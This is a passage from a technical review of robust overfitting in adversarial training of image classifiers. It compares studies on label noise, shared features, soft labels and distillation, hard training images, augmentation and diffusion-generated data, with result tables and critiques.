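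Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels in a perturbed training set, for an attack that knows the true class probabilities:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − (a sampling term that shrinks as N grows)

Here q, called data quality, is the average true probability of the labelled class over the clean images. L limits the slope of that probability, and σₘ and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures within the budget. When ε is small, the bound rises with ε and falls as q rises. This agrees with the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets and with Dong and colleagues' finding that robust overfitting depends on the quality of the training images.

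But the bound requires σₘ to be positive, so the true probability must curve upwards in every direction. It cannot do so around an image where it peaks, as one would expect it to for the clearest images. The bound also stops rising with ε once the ε² term is large enough.

A change of 8/255 also seems unlikely to alter the true class of many photographs. People could still read Goodfellow's handwritten digits after changes about eight times as large. If "true probability" refers to human judgement, there may be little label noise.

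### Overfitting to fixed perturbations, and a late recovery

To separate the labels from the rest of adversarial training, Dong and colleagues used an already robust network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on those fixed images. At large perturbations, such as 16/255, the test error rose late in training. It did not rise when they left the images unperturbed or added random noise of up to 80/255. This kind of overfitting can therefore occur even when the attack is not recomputed throughout training.

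The comparison with random noise is weaker evidence about labels because an attack, unlike noise, adds patterns that consistently push an image towards particular wrong classes. A network might overfit to those patterns even if the label still fit the image.

In ordinary training on data with many wrong labels, double descent can occur over epochs as well as over network sizes. If perturbed images also have wrong labels, as the label-noise theory holds, robust test error should eventually fall again with much longer training. Rice and colleagues saw no such recovery, but most of their runs lasted only 200 epochs.

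Dong and colleagues trained for far longer at a fixed learning rate. With a fairly large Wide ResNet, robust test error fell, rose, and then began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. With a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose, without a second fall. A small network kept improving throughout. Researchers had already seen the same dependence on network size in ordinary training with wrong labels.

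Robust overfitting may therefore be the middle part of a longer curve. The prediction based on label noise was correct, but wrong labels raise test error by making the network depend more on the particular images in its training set, and anything else with that effect might produce the same curve. The recovery is of little practical use, since early stopping gives a good network after about 100 epochs.

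### Features that several classes share

According to Wei and colleagues, one-hot labels can do harm even when they are correct, because training on them reduces the network's use of features that several classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels. Detecting wheels makes it easy to distinguish a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck", which adds to the loss on a picture of a car. Early in training the loss is high, and any useful feature reduces it. Later, the network can reduce the loss further by giving less weight to wheels and more to features that only cars have. Wei and colleagues suggest that robust test accuracy falls because the network stops using the shared features.

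They measure how much a network relies on shared features in four steps.

1. The last layer computes the score of class i as z_i = Σₖ W_ik gₖ(x), where gₖ(x) is the strength of feature k in image x and W_ik is the weight of that feature for class i. The attribution vector A_i(x) lists the separate terms of this sum, so it records how much each feature contributes to the score.
2. For each class, they average the attribution vectors of its perturbed test images, which gives one vector A_i per class.
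3. The correlation matrix C contains the cosine similarity between the vectors of every two classes, C_ij = A_i·A_j / (‖A_i‖ ‖A_j‖).
4. The class attribution similarity, or CAS, adds up the positive entries off the diagonal: CAS = Σ_{i≠j} max(C_ij, 0).

Suppose the features are wheels, a car roof and a truck bed. If the vector is (2, 3, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 3) for trucks, their similarity is 4/13, or about 0.31. If the network stops using wheels, the vectors become (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the similarity drops to 0. Ten classes give 90 off-diagonal entries, so CAS cannot exceed 90.

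In the run where robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108, several pairs of classes already had fairly similar vectors at epoch 70. At epoch 108, more pairs were similar and the similarities were stronger. By the end of training, the similarities were much weaker. Wei and colleagues also report exact scores for three budgets. The last column gives robust accuracy at the same three points.

| Budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best checkpoint | CAS at last checkpoint | Robust accuracy |
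|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% → 47.8% → 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% → 38.7% → 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% → 31.3% → 28.1% |

At 8/255, the average positive similarity per pair fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. Shared features also declined on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and under an ℓ2 budget. The decline also appeared when Wei and colleagues compared each image with its most similar counterpart in another class, instead of averaging over classes first. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is slight, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed. Heat maps of individual images, which highlight the regions that influence a decision, seem to show the same narrowing of features.

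At the two perturbation sizes above 8/255, networks have fewer shared features to lose, and CAS falls by only 10.2 and 9.1, compared with 16.6 at 8/255. But the share of robust accuracy lost hardly changes, so CAS is only loosely related to the loss of robustness.

Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler problem. It has three classes, and each class has one exclusive feature and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature that is present follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a feature that is absent is zero. The classifier is linear, with one weight w₁ for all exclusive features and another, w₂, for all shared ones. Its loss is the higher of the two wrong scores minus the right score, under the worst perturbation. With a penalty on the weights, the average loss is

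(2ε − μ)w₁ + (2ε − μ + σ/√π)w₂ + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

The extra term σ/√π penalises shared features. It arises because each wrong class shares a feature with the right one, and the loss uses the higher wrong score. The loss is lowest at w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or at w₂ = 0 if the second formula is negative. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the classifier stops using shared features once ε exceeds 0.36, but uses exclusive ones up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues also prove that the probability of ranking the right class above any given wrong class under attack rises with w₂ until w₂ equals w₁. The loss therefore discourages the use of features that would have helped. Moving 10% of the label's weight to the other classes raises the 0.36 threshold to 0.41.

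The theorem shows how a loss function can give too little weight to shared features, but it does not reproduce robust overfitting. It averages over the whole distribution, so there is no separate training set to overfit. It also describes only the final solution, which has no shared features above the threshold. The real networks learned these features and then lost them.

### Which soft labels prevent the fall?

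If one-hot labels cause the fall, replacing them should prevent it. The table compares several replacements on CIFAR-10, using 18-layer residual networks and AutoAttack. Robust accuracies are in percent, and the fall is in percentage points.

| Labels or method | Best | Last | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 | *Exploring Memorization* |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 | same |
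| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 | same |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 | same |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 | same |
| One-hot labels | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | Dong and colleagues |
| Self-distillation, usual settings | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 | same |
| Self-distillation, tuned settings | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 | same |

Label smoothing adds the same small amount of uncertainty to every image's label, and it prevented only about a fifth of the fall. Methods that adapt the label to the image did much better. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image, and penalises the network when its prediction for the perturbed image differs from that average. Self-adaptive training gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the labels. Another method reduced the fall to 0.59 points, but it combines distillation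 with averaging of the network's weights, so the result can't be attributed to the labels alone.

In self-distillation, one adversarially trained network provides the labels for a second network of the same design. Dong and colleagues divided the first network's scores by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1. They then averaged these probabilities with the one-hot label, giving the probabilities weight λ and the one-hot label the rest. They chose the T and λ whose labels best predicted the classes of perturbed validation images. On CIFAR-10 these were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, compared with the usual 2 and 0.5. The fall in robust accuracy almost disappeared, and even the best checkpoint was 1.7 points more robust than with one-hot labels. On CIFAR-100 the same method reduced the fall from 5.04 to 0.12 points.

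Dong and colleagues explain this success by arguing that a robust network's predictions approximate the true class probabilities. They prove a bound on the error, but it is probably too loose to be informative for photographs. The bound depends on how many small regions are needed to cover the training images. Different photographs usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so nearly every image needs its own region. For ten classes, the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible error. The experiments are much better evidence that the adjusted labels work than this theorem is.

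Co-teaching is the most informative row because it does not soften the labels. It trains two networks together, and each selects training images for the other, leaving out those whose labels look wrong. The remaining images kept their one-hot labels, yet robust accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. One-hot labels may therefore do little harm on most images, and most of the damage may come from a smaller group that the network struggles to fit.

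### Why some robust teachers fail to help

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to match the predictions of a teacher, usually larger and more robust, on perturbed images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that the most robust teacher often does not produce the most robust student. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with four publicly available Wide ResNet teachers. In the table, the first number in a teacher's name is its depth and the second is its width factor. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the fall is measured under 20 steps of PGD.

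| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's fall from best to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

The smallest of these teachers produced the worst student, so the difference in size between teacher and student, which earlier work had blamed, cannot be the whole explanation. On images perturbed to fool the student, the two teachers with poor students still gave nearly all the probability to the correct class, while the other two made less confident predictions. Very confident predictions are almost the same as one-hot labels, so the poor students had lost most of the benefit of soft labels.

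The four teachers differ in many other ways, so Lee and Chung also varied the confidence of the labels directly. They mixed increasing amounts of the true one-hot label into the predictions of the WRN-70-16, a good teacher. With more of the true label, the student overfitted more, and its predictions under attack depended more on which training images it had seen. This experiment gives better evidence than a comparison between teachers that the labels matter, because the teacher stayed the same.

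They also tried the opposite, giving less weight to images on which the teacher was very confident. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, this reduced the student's fall from 5.44 to 0.93 points. But their method also used a different distillation loss from the baseline, so the weighting may not account for the whole improvement.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later study by the same two researchers, examines which images make a confident teacher harmful. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, with ten random starts for each of six training methods, and used the best checkpoint from each run. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. The study calls these images robustly unlearnable for that network design. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student has to match that confidence. It cannot find a robust feature that supports the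 answer, so it memorises irrelevant details of the image.

Cross-entropy loss pushes a class's score in proportion to the label's probability for that class minus the student's. Suppose the student gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. A one-hot label then pushes the correct class's score up with a strength of 0.5, and training continues to raise it until the student is almost certain. If the teacher also gives each class 0.5, there is no push on either score.

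The study compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a one-hot prediction and about 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. On the unlearnable images, the confident teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 and the uncertain one had 1.882. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their best and last checkpoints, compared with 0.53 for students of the uncertain teacher. The confident teacher was 8.4 points more robust than the uncertain one under AutoAttack, but its students were 9.9 points less robust than the uncertain teacher's students.

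Across a wider set of 19 teachers, entropy on these images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robustness. The teacher's own robustness did not help identify a good teacher.

In the study, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 also served as the teacher for a new network with the same architecture. The student overfitted less when the teacher was the best checkpoint, and its decline was worse when the teacher was the last checkpoint. This makes sense if the last checkpoint has memorised the hard images and become confident about them.

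This explanation also accounts for the effect of the perturbation budget. At 2/255 there were only 38 unlearnable images, and the robust accuracies of students from four different teachers were within 2 points of each other. At 8/255 there were 5,217 unlearnable images, and the accuracies differed by 13.6 points. A larger budget can lead to more memorisation, even though it makes no label wrong, because the network can classify fewer images robustly.

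### Does it matter whether the labels are right?

A further experiment in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable images. PGD training still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images, and robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. If overfitting depended on how badly the labels fit the images, the shuffling should have made it much worse. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images, however, did serious damage.

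This also clarifies the earlier result with random labels. PGD training cannot fit a training set whose labels are all random, but it can memorise random labels for a tenth of the images when the other labels are correct.

For a ResNet-18, the correct labels of these hard images were apparently no more useful than random ones. That fits the broad claim that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels, but it does not support the narrower claim that perturbations have made the labels wrong, because larger networks can classify most images of this kind. Only 1,559 images were unlearnable for a WRN-34-10, against 8,979 for the much smaller MobileNet-V2. But these are training images, so a larger network may already have memorised some of them by its best checkpoint.

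### Do networks lose robustness because they lose shared features?

Soft labels affect shared features as well as robust accuracy. When Wei and colleagues trained a network with distillation, its CAS hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints, and it showed little robust overfitting. One would expect this result if losing shared features causes the fall in robust accuracy, but also if memorising hard images causes both the loss and the fall.

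Their own figures show that CAS alone does not determine robustness. At 8/255, the last checkpoint had a CAS of 9.0, far below the 16.7 at epoch 10, but its robust accuracy was 5.6 points higher. The same happened at 12/255 and 16/255. Shared features could still matter, because networks learn many other things after epoch 10.

Catastrophic overfitting is another reason for doubt. In one-step training, Wei and colleagues found that CAS dropped to 2.1 when robust accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and they suggest that losing shared features partly causes this collapse too. But the failure of the one-step attack is a better-established cause, so the loss of shared features is more likely to be a consequence. The same could be true in robust overfitting.

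The co-teaching result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one-hot labels make a network stop using shared features on every image. Co-teaching kept one-hot labels for the images it selected, which would still have discouraged the network from using wheels to recognise cars, yet most of the fall in robust accuracy disappeared. Measuring CAS in a co-taught network would show whether it had kept its shared features despite these labels.

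A more direct test would keep the one-hot labels and add a penalty that stops CAS from falling. If robust test accuracy then did not fall, the loss of shared features would probably be a cause of robust overfitting. If accuracy fell as usual, the loss would be a side effect. Wei and colleagues measured how the features change but did not run such an experiment.

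## Which training images cause the fall, and does more data prevent it?

If a network loses robustness by memorising a minority of hard images, it should stay robust when trained without them. Three groups of researchers tested this by removing part of the data. Two concluded that hard images cause the fall, and the third concluded that images with small losses do. These conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the groups measured difficulty at different times, so the same image can count as hard and also have a small loss.

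### Training without the hardest images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measured how reliably a network learns each image. (They are also the researchers behind the label-noise theory.) Their measure of quality, which they call learning stability, is the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

s(x) = (number of epochs t with f_t(x + δ) = y) / T

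Here f_t is the network at epoch t, δ is the perturbation that the attack finds at that epoch, and T is the number of epochs. An image that the network classifies correctly in 150 of 200 epochs has a stability of 0.75. The values varied between set-ups, but the images ranked similarly across random starts, training methods and network designs. Dong and colleagues therefore combined several runs into one ranking and called the images at the bottom low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous, but after inspecting them, they judged that wrong labels did not fully explain the low quality. In ordinary training, the lower-ranked half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the higher-ranked half.

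The result was the reverse in adversarial training. Dong and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on each half, with equal numbers of images from every class, and robust test accuracy hardly fell when the network was trained on the better half. They then removed images step by step, worst first, and trained a new network each time. The fall vanished once they had removed about 30% of the images with PGD training and about 50% with TRADES. When they removed the same numbers of images at random, a marked fall remained, so the smaller training set does not explain the result. Removing the worst 40% of CIFAR-10 lowered PGD training's best robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point.

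Thirty per cent of CIFAR-10 is 15,000 images, almost three times the 5,217 that no ResNet-18 could classify robustly in the distillation experiments. So the harmful images probably include many that a network can learn only late or unreliably.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked images by loss instead. They averaged each image's adversarial loss over all epochs and defined its difficulty score as the share of training images with a higher average, counting ties as half, so the hardest images score close to 0 and the easiest close to 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000 images of CIFAR-10, a random 10,000 or the hardest 10,000. Robust test accuracy fell with the random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, PGD training overfitted even more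 and did not produce a robust network.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the whole set, as is usual, and tracked the loss in ten groups of images ordered from hardest to easiest. The loss fell fastest in the easiest group early in training and in the hard groups late in training, when robust test error was rising. Hard images could still improve robustness when Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set from the easiest images upwards, but only with early stopping.

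They also proved a result for logistic regression on simulated data. Each class is a mixture of clouds of points, and the clouds nearest the other class are the hardest. If the classifier trains only on points from cloud l, its error under attack is

R = Σₖ pₖ Φ(rₖ g(r_l) − ε)

where pₖ is the share of test points in cloud k, rₖ is the distance of that cloud's centre from the true boundary, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. The factor g describes how well the learned direction matches the true one. It rises with r_l, so easier training data gives a lower robust error.

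Liu and colleagues also state that the advantage of easy data always grows with the perturbation budget, which would help explain why robust overfitting does too. But in their formula, the advantage grows only up to a certain budget and then shrinks. If rₖg is 1 after training on hard data and 2 after training on easy data, the two errors differ by 13.6 points at ε = 0, 34.1 points at ε = 1, and 13.6 points again at ε = 3, where both classifiers fail on most inputs. The theorem also covers only fully trained classifiers, so it does not describe a fall during training.

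### Small-loss images and MLCAT

Yu and colleagues had found that robust test accuracy does not fall at small budgets, where most training images have small losses. At large budgets, many images have large losses and many others have small ones, so either group might cause the fall. To find out which, they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, leaving out images in particular ranges of loss. Robust test accuracy still fell clearly when they left out large-loss images from about epoch 100, but it did not when they left out small-loss images from the beginning.

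They also split the small-loss images into those whose losses were already small before the first learning-rate cut and those whose losses became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the fall.

Discarding these images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps them but stops the network from fitting them too closely. It handles each batch as follows.

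1. Attack the images and compute their losses.
2. Leave the loss unchanged for every image at or above a minimum, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100.
3. Raise the loss of every other image.
4. Average the losses and update the weights.

Step 3 has two versions. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss by whatever factor brings it up to the minimum, so an image with a loss of 0.1 has 15 times its usual influence on the weights. Weight perturbation makes a small change to the weights, chosen to raise the total loss of the small-loss images, and computes those images' loss at the changed weights. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at the best and last checkpoints.

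| Network | Method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD training | 52.29 → 44.43 | 47.99 → 42.08 |
| PreActResNet-18 | MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 → 56.87 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| PreActResNet-18 | MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 → 57.65 | 50.70 → 50.32 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 55.57 → 47.37 | 52.13 → 46.09 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | MLCAT, loss scaling | 64.73 → 63.94 | 35.00 → 34.51 |
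| Wide ResNet-34-10 | MLCAT, weight perturbation | 62.50 → 61.91 | 54.65 → 54.56 |

Loss scaling seems to remove the fall when robustness is measured with PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the best checkpoint from training with loss scaling is far less robust than even the last checkpoint of plain PGD training, so there was little robustness to lose. Yu and colleagues attribute this low robustness to a known side effect of scaling the loss, and say they designed the loss-scaling version only to test the cause of the fall.

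Weight perturbation still nearly removes the fall on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and on SVHN it reduces the fall from 4.73 to 2.14 points with the smaller network. But the method can work without singling out small-loss images. *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) later reported that an older method, which perturbs the weights for all images, cut the fall to 0.27 points, compared with 0.08 for MLCAT. The success of MLCAT is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments that removed images.

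### Can an image be both hard and small-loss?

A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of e^(−1.5), or about 22%. "Small-loss" on CIFAR-10 therefore covers any image on which the network does moderately well under attack, which is most of the training set near the end of a long run. The label also describes an image at only one point in training, whereas the two hardness rankings cover the whole run.

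| Study | Measure | Period | What prevents the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | How often the network is right under attack | Whole run | Removing the worst 30% (PGD training) |
| Liu and colleagues | Average adversarial loss | Whole run | Training on the 10,000 easiest images |
| Yu and colleagues (2022) | Current adversarial loss | Each batch | Ignoring images while their loss is small |

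An image that the network memorises late has a high average loss over training but a small loss by the end. Ignoring small-loss images then works like early stopping for each image separately, because the network stops training on an image once it does moderately well on it. This would keep the network from memorising hard images, and they wouldn't need to be identified first.

A small loss does not seem to be harmful in itself. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 10,000 easiest images had low losses for most of training, yet training on them alone caused no fall. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the images that did the most damage were those whose losses became small only after epoch 100, and these are probably images that the model learns more slowly.

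Removing the images that still had large losses at epoch 100 did not stop robust test accuracy from falling, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that hard images cause the fall. Perhaps the network had already begun to memorise other hard images by then, or the range of losses removed was too narrow, since Dong and colleagues had to remove almost a third of the training set. It would be more informative to wait until most losses are small, and then ignore either only the hard images or only the easy ones, using a ranking from earlier runs.

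Giving hard images less weight also helps. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability the network assigned to its correct class under attack. They tried this in a fast 38-epoch training method that reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next. The weighting raised a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. With soft labels based on the network's past predictions, accuracy reached 51.17%.

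Yu, Shi and colleagues point out that two schemes seem to prevent the fall even though they weight images in opposite ways. Loss scaling strengthens the influence of small-loss images, while an earlier scheme weakens it. This apparent contradiction may arise mostly because the schemes were tested with weak attacks. Loss scaling does badly under AutoAttack, and Liu and colleagues note that attacks tailored to the earlier scheme defeated it.

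### Do the images or the perturbations cause the fall?

A perturbed image has two parts, the original photograph and the perturbation. Yu, Shi and colleagues tried to find out which of them matters. They trained three copies of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the same way up to epoch 100, and from then on treated the images with an adversarial loss below 1.5 differently:

- the first copy trained on them as usual;
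- the second did not train on them at all;
- the third trained on the original photographs without perturbations.

Robust test accuracy fell severely in the first and third copies but much less in the second. The second and third differ only in whether the photographs are present, so Yu, Shi and colleagues concluded that the photographs, not the perturbations, cause the fall.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The third copy did ordinary training on most of its images, which does not make a network robust, so its robust accuracy may have fallen because it was losing what it had learned. The first copy's may have fallen for a different reason. No fourth copy could test perturbations alone, because a perturbation has no meaning without a photograph. The perturbations must also play some part, since with a budget of zero for all images there is no adversarial training and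 hardly any robustness to lose.

A related experiment varied the perturbation budget for small-loss images only. The test budget stayed at 8/255, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Budget for small-loss images | Best | Last | Fall in points | Clean accuracy at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.17% | 36.61% | 8.56 | 84.57% |
| 8/255 | 47.74% | 41.42% | 6.32 | 81.92% |
| 16/255 | 49.11% | 46.24% | 2.87 | 77.48% |
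| 24/255 | 46.86% | 44.63% | 2.23 | 74.24% |

Stronger perturbations make these images harder to fit, and the fall gets smaller. Yu, Shi and colleagues say the network shows almost no robust overfitting beyond a threshold such as 16/255, but it still lost 2.87 points at 16/255. Even the best of the four last checkpoints, at 46.24%, was less robust than the best checkpoint of normal training.

Their explanation is that the network learns "non-effective" features, which remain reliable under attack on the training images but not on the test images. As the network gets better at the training images than at the test images, it learns more of these features, until they dominate. This fits the experiments, but it is close to a definition of robust overfitting and does not let us predict which features will fail to carry over. The most useful part may be its prediction that extra data should help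 only if it narrows the difference between how well the network handles training and test images.

### More varied images

Augmentation reduces such a difference by randomly changing the training images. In the 2020 tests by Rice and colleagues, cutout and mixup reduced the fall but did not beat early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) studied hardness and diversity, two properties that might determine whether an augmentation helps.

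An augmentation's hardness is measured on a network trained on unaugmented images. It is the network's robust accuracy on the normal test images divided by its robust accuracy on augmented ones. If these are 50% and 40%, the hardness is 1.25. Harder augmentations made the fall smaller, but beyond a certain point they lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Small networks reached that point at a lower hardness.

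Diversity is how much the changes vary. Li and Spratling tested its effect by cutting a patch from each image, either always in the same place or in a new place each time. With patches of the same size, the fall was much smaller when the patch moved. This fits the idea that the network memorises individual images, since an image that keeps changing is harder to memorise. A large enough fixed patch also reduced the fall, so variety is not the only thing that helps.

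Their own augmentation, IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), combines flips, varied crops, changes of colour or shape, and random erasing. The table compares it with other augmentations for a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated with AutoAttack. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another, while AutoAugment and TrivialAugment apply changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

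| Augmentation | Best | Last | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and simple crops | 48.21% | 42.46% | 5.7 |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 1.4 |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 1.6 |
| AutoAugment with cutout | 49.15% | 48.71% | 0.4 |
| TrivialAugment with cutout | 48.83% | 48.62% | 0.2 |
| IDBH, strong version | 50.74% | 49.99% | 0.8 |

A useful baseline is the 48.21% that early stopping gives with simple crops. The last checkpoint beats it by 1.78 points with IDBH, but by half a point or less with AutoAugment or TrivialAugment. Earlier work had reported a much larger gain from AutoAugment, but Li and Spratling found that this work relied on an attack that can overestimate the robustness of networks trained with AutoAugment.

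A small fall can also mean that a network never became very robust. With a narrow Wide ResNet, TrivialAugment cut the fall to 0.1 points, but the network's best robust accuracy was 42.06%. The same network trained with simple crops still had 43.84% at the end of training. The fall can also return in a larger network. When a Wide ResNet ten times as wide was trained with IDBH, its robust accuracy fell 1.8 points, from 55.83% to 54.01%. With weight perturbation and a weaker version of IDBH, its best robust accuracy was 57.88% and its final robust accuracy was 57.68%.

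In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had already improved robustness by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. Weight averaging alone did not prevent the fall. In their TRADES runs with a Wide ResNet-28-10 and no averaging, robust accuracy fell with cutout but not with CutMix or mixup. Mixup had the lowest peak of the three. With averaging, the CutMix network's robust accuracy kept rising until the end of training, and their best model reached 60.07%.

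These CutMix results do not hold everywhere. Using PGD training and a smaller network, Li and Spratling saw a fall of 1.6 points without weight averaging and 3.1 points with it. The evidence for diversity is more consistent. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) also reports robust overfitting on training sets with very uneven class sizes, and attributes the improvement from augmentation to more diverse training data.

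### Delaying, shrinking and removing the fall

New images add more variety than altered copies of old ones. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 photographs with pseudo-labels, robust test accuracy no longer fell after the learning rate cut. Their accuracy curve was clearer than the noisy one from the 2020 tests, which also used 500,000 extra images.

The additional images can be synthetic. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated them with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. For CIFAR-10, the model was trained only on the original training images, so it added no outside data. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, 30% original and 70% generated, so training time stayed the same however many generated images were available.

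The next table shows results for a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. The second column is the average number of times each generated image appears during the run, calculated from the 30:70 mixture. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Uses of each | Peak at epoch | Best | Last | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
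| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | under 1 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

Using 50,000 generated images mainly delayed the fall. The peak came 80 epochs later, but most of the fall remained. With 100,000, the peak came even later and the fall was a little over half its original size. Part of this reduction may be because only 126 epochs were left after the peak, compared with 309 without generated images. With 500,000 or more, there was no fall within the run. The differences between the best and last results were about as small as the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.12 points at one million images.

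Robust accuracy might still fall after 400 epochs, so Wang and colleagues also trained for up to 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images. In the longest run, robust accuracy peaked at 67.31% at epoch 2,358 and ended at 67.30%. At this scale, the fall has not appeared at any training length tried so far. With 500,000 or a million images, the evidence covers only 400 epochs.

These runs also show that repeating the original photographs is not enough to cause the fall. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after the network had seen each photograph 91 times. In the 2,400-epoch run, where originals made up a fifth of each batch, the network saw each photograph about 480 times and its robust accuracy still did not fall. The many other images may keep the network from relying on details that help with only one photograph. The results for repeated generated images fit this idea,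 since the fall shrank when each one was used fewer times.

The amount of data alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the fall. Dong and colleagues nearly prevented it with 25,000 well-chosen photographs, while a network trained on 50,000 photographs and 100,000 generated images still lost 5.43 points. It matters more whether the network can keep lowering its training loss by learning features that also work on new images.

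The quality of the generated images matters as well as their variety. Wang and colleagues measured quality by FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. They compared a million images made with 5 steps of noise removal to a million made with 20. With 20 steps, FID fell from 35.54 to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose from 57.78% to 63.35%. Even the 5-step images gave better results than no generated images. For sets of up to a million images, they used a standard classifier to select the generated images it classified most confidently, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. But larger sets prevented the fall without this selection, so it was not necessary.

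With a million generated images, other augmentation no longer helped. Flips and simple crops gave 63.35%, compared with 63.30% for cutout, 63.24% for IDBH and 62.81% for CutMix.

### Longer training and larger networks

Longer training becomes worthwhile when robust accuracy no longer falls. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues reached a final robust accuracy of 63.84% in 400 epochs, 65.63% in 800 and 67.30% in 2,400. Doubling the training time gained almost 1.8 points, and then tripling it gained less than 1.7. Adding images without training longer helped even less relative to the increase. At 400 epochs, a hundredfold increase from 500,000 to 50 million images raised the best robust accuracy by only 1.8 points, probably because the network was too small, or trained too briefly, to make use of them.

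With a million generated images and the same 400 epochs, the larger Wide ResNet-70-16 (about 267 million weights) reached 65.54% robust accuracy, 2.2 points above the Wide ResNet-28-10 (36 million). With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 70.69%, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in early 2023. The same method reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100.

The Wide ResNet-94-16 that Lee and Chung used as a teacher in 2025 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about 20 points higher than Rice and colleagues achieved with early stopping in 2020.

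Even with large amounts of generated data, robust accuracy is well below clean accuracy. The network with 70.69% robust accuracy classified 93.25% of unperturbed test images correctly, so attacks within the budget turned correct answers into wrong ones on more than a fifth of the test set.

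## Does the attack used in training stop doing its job?

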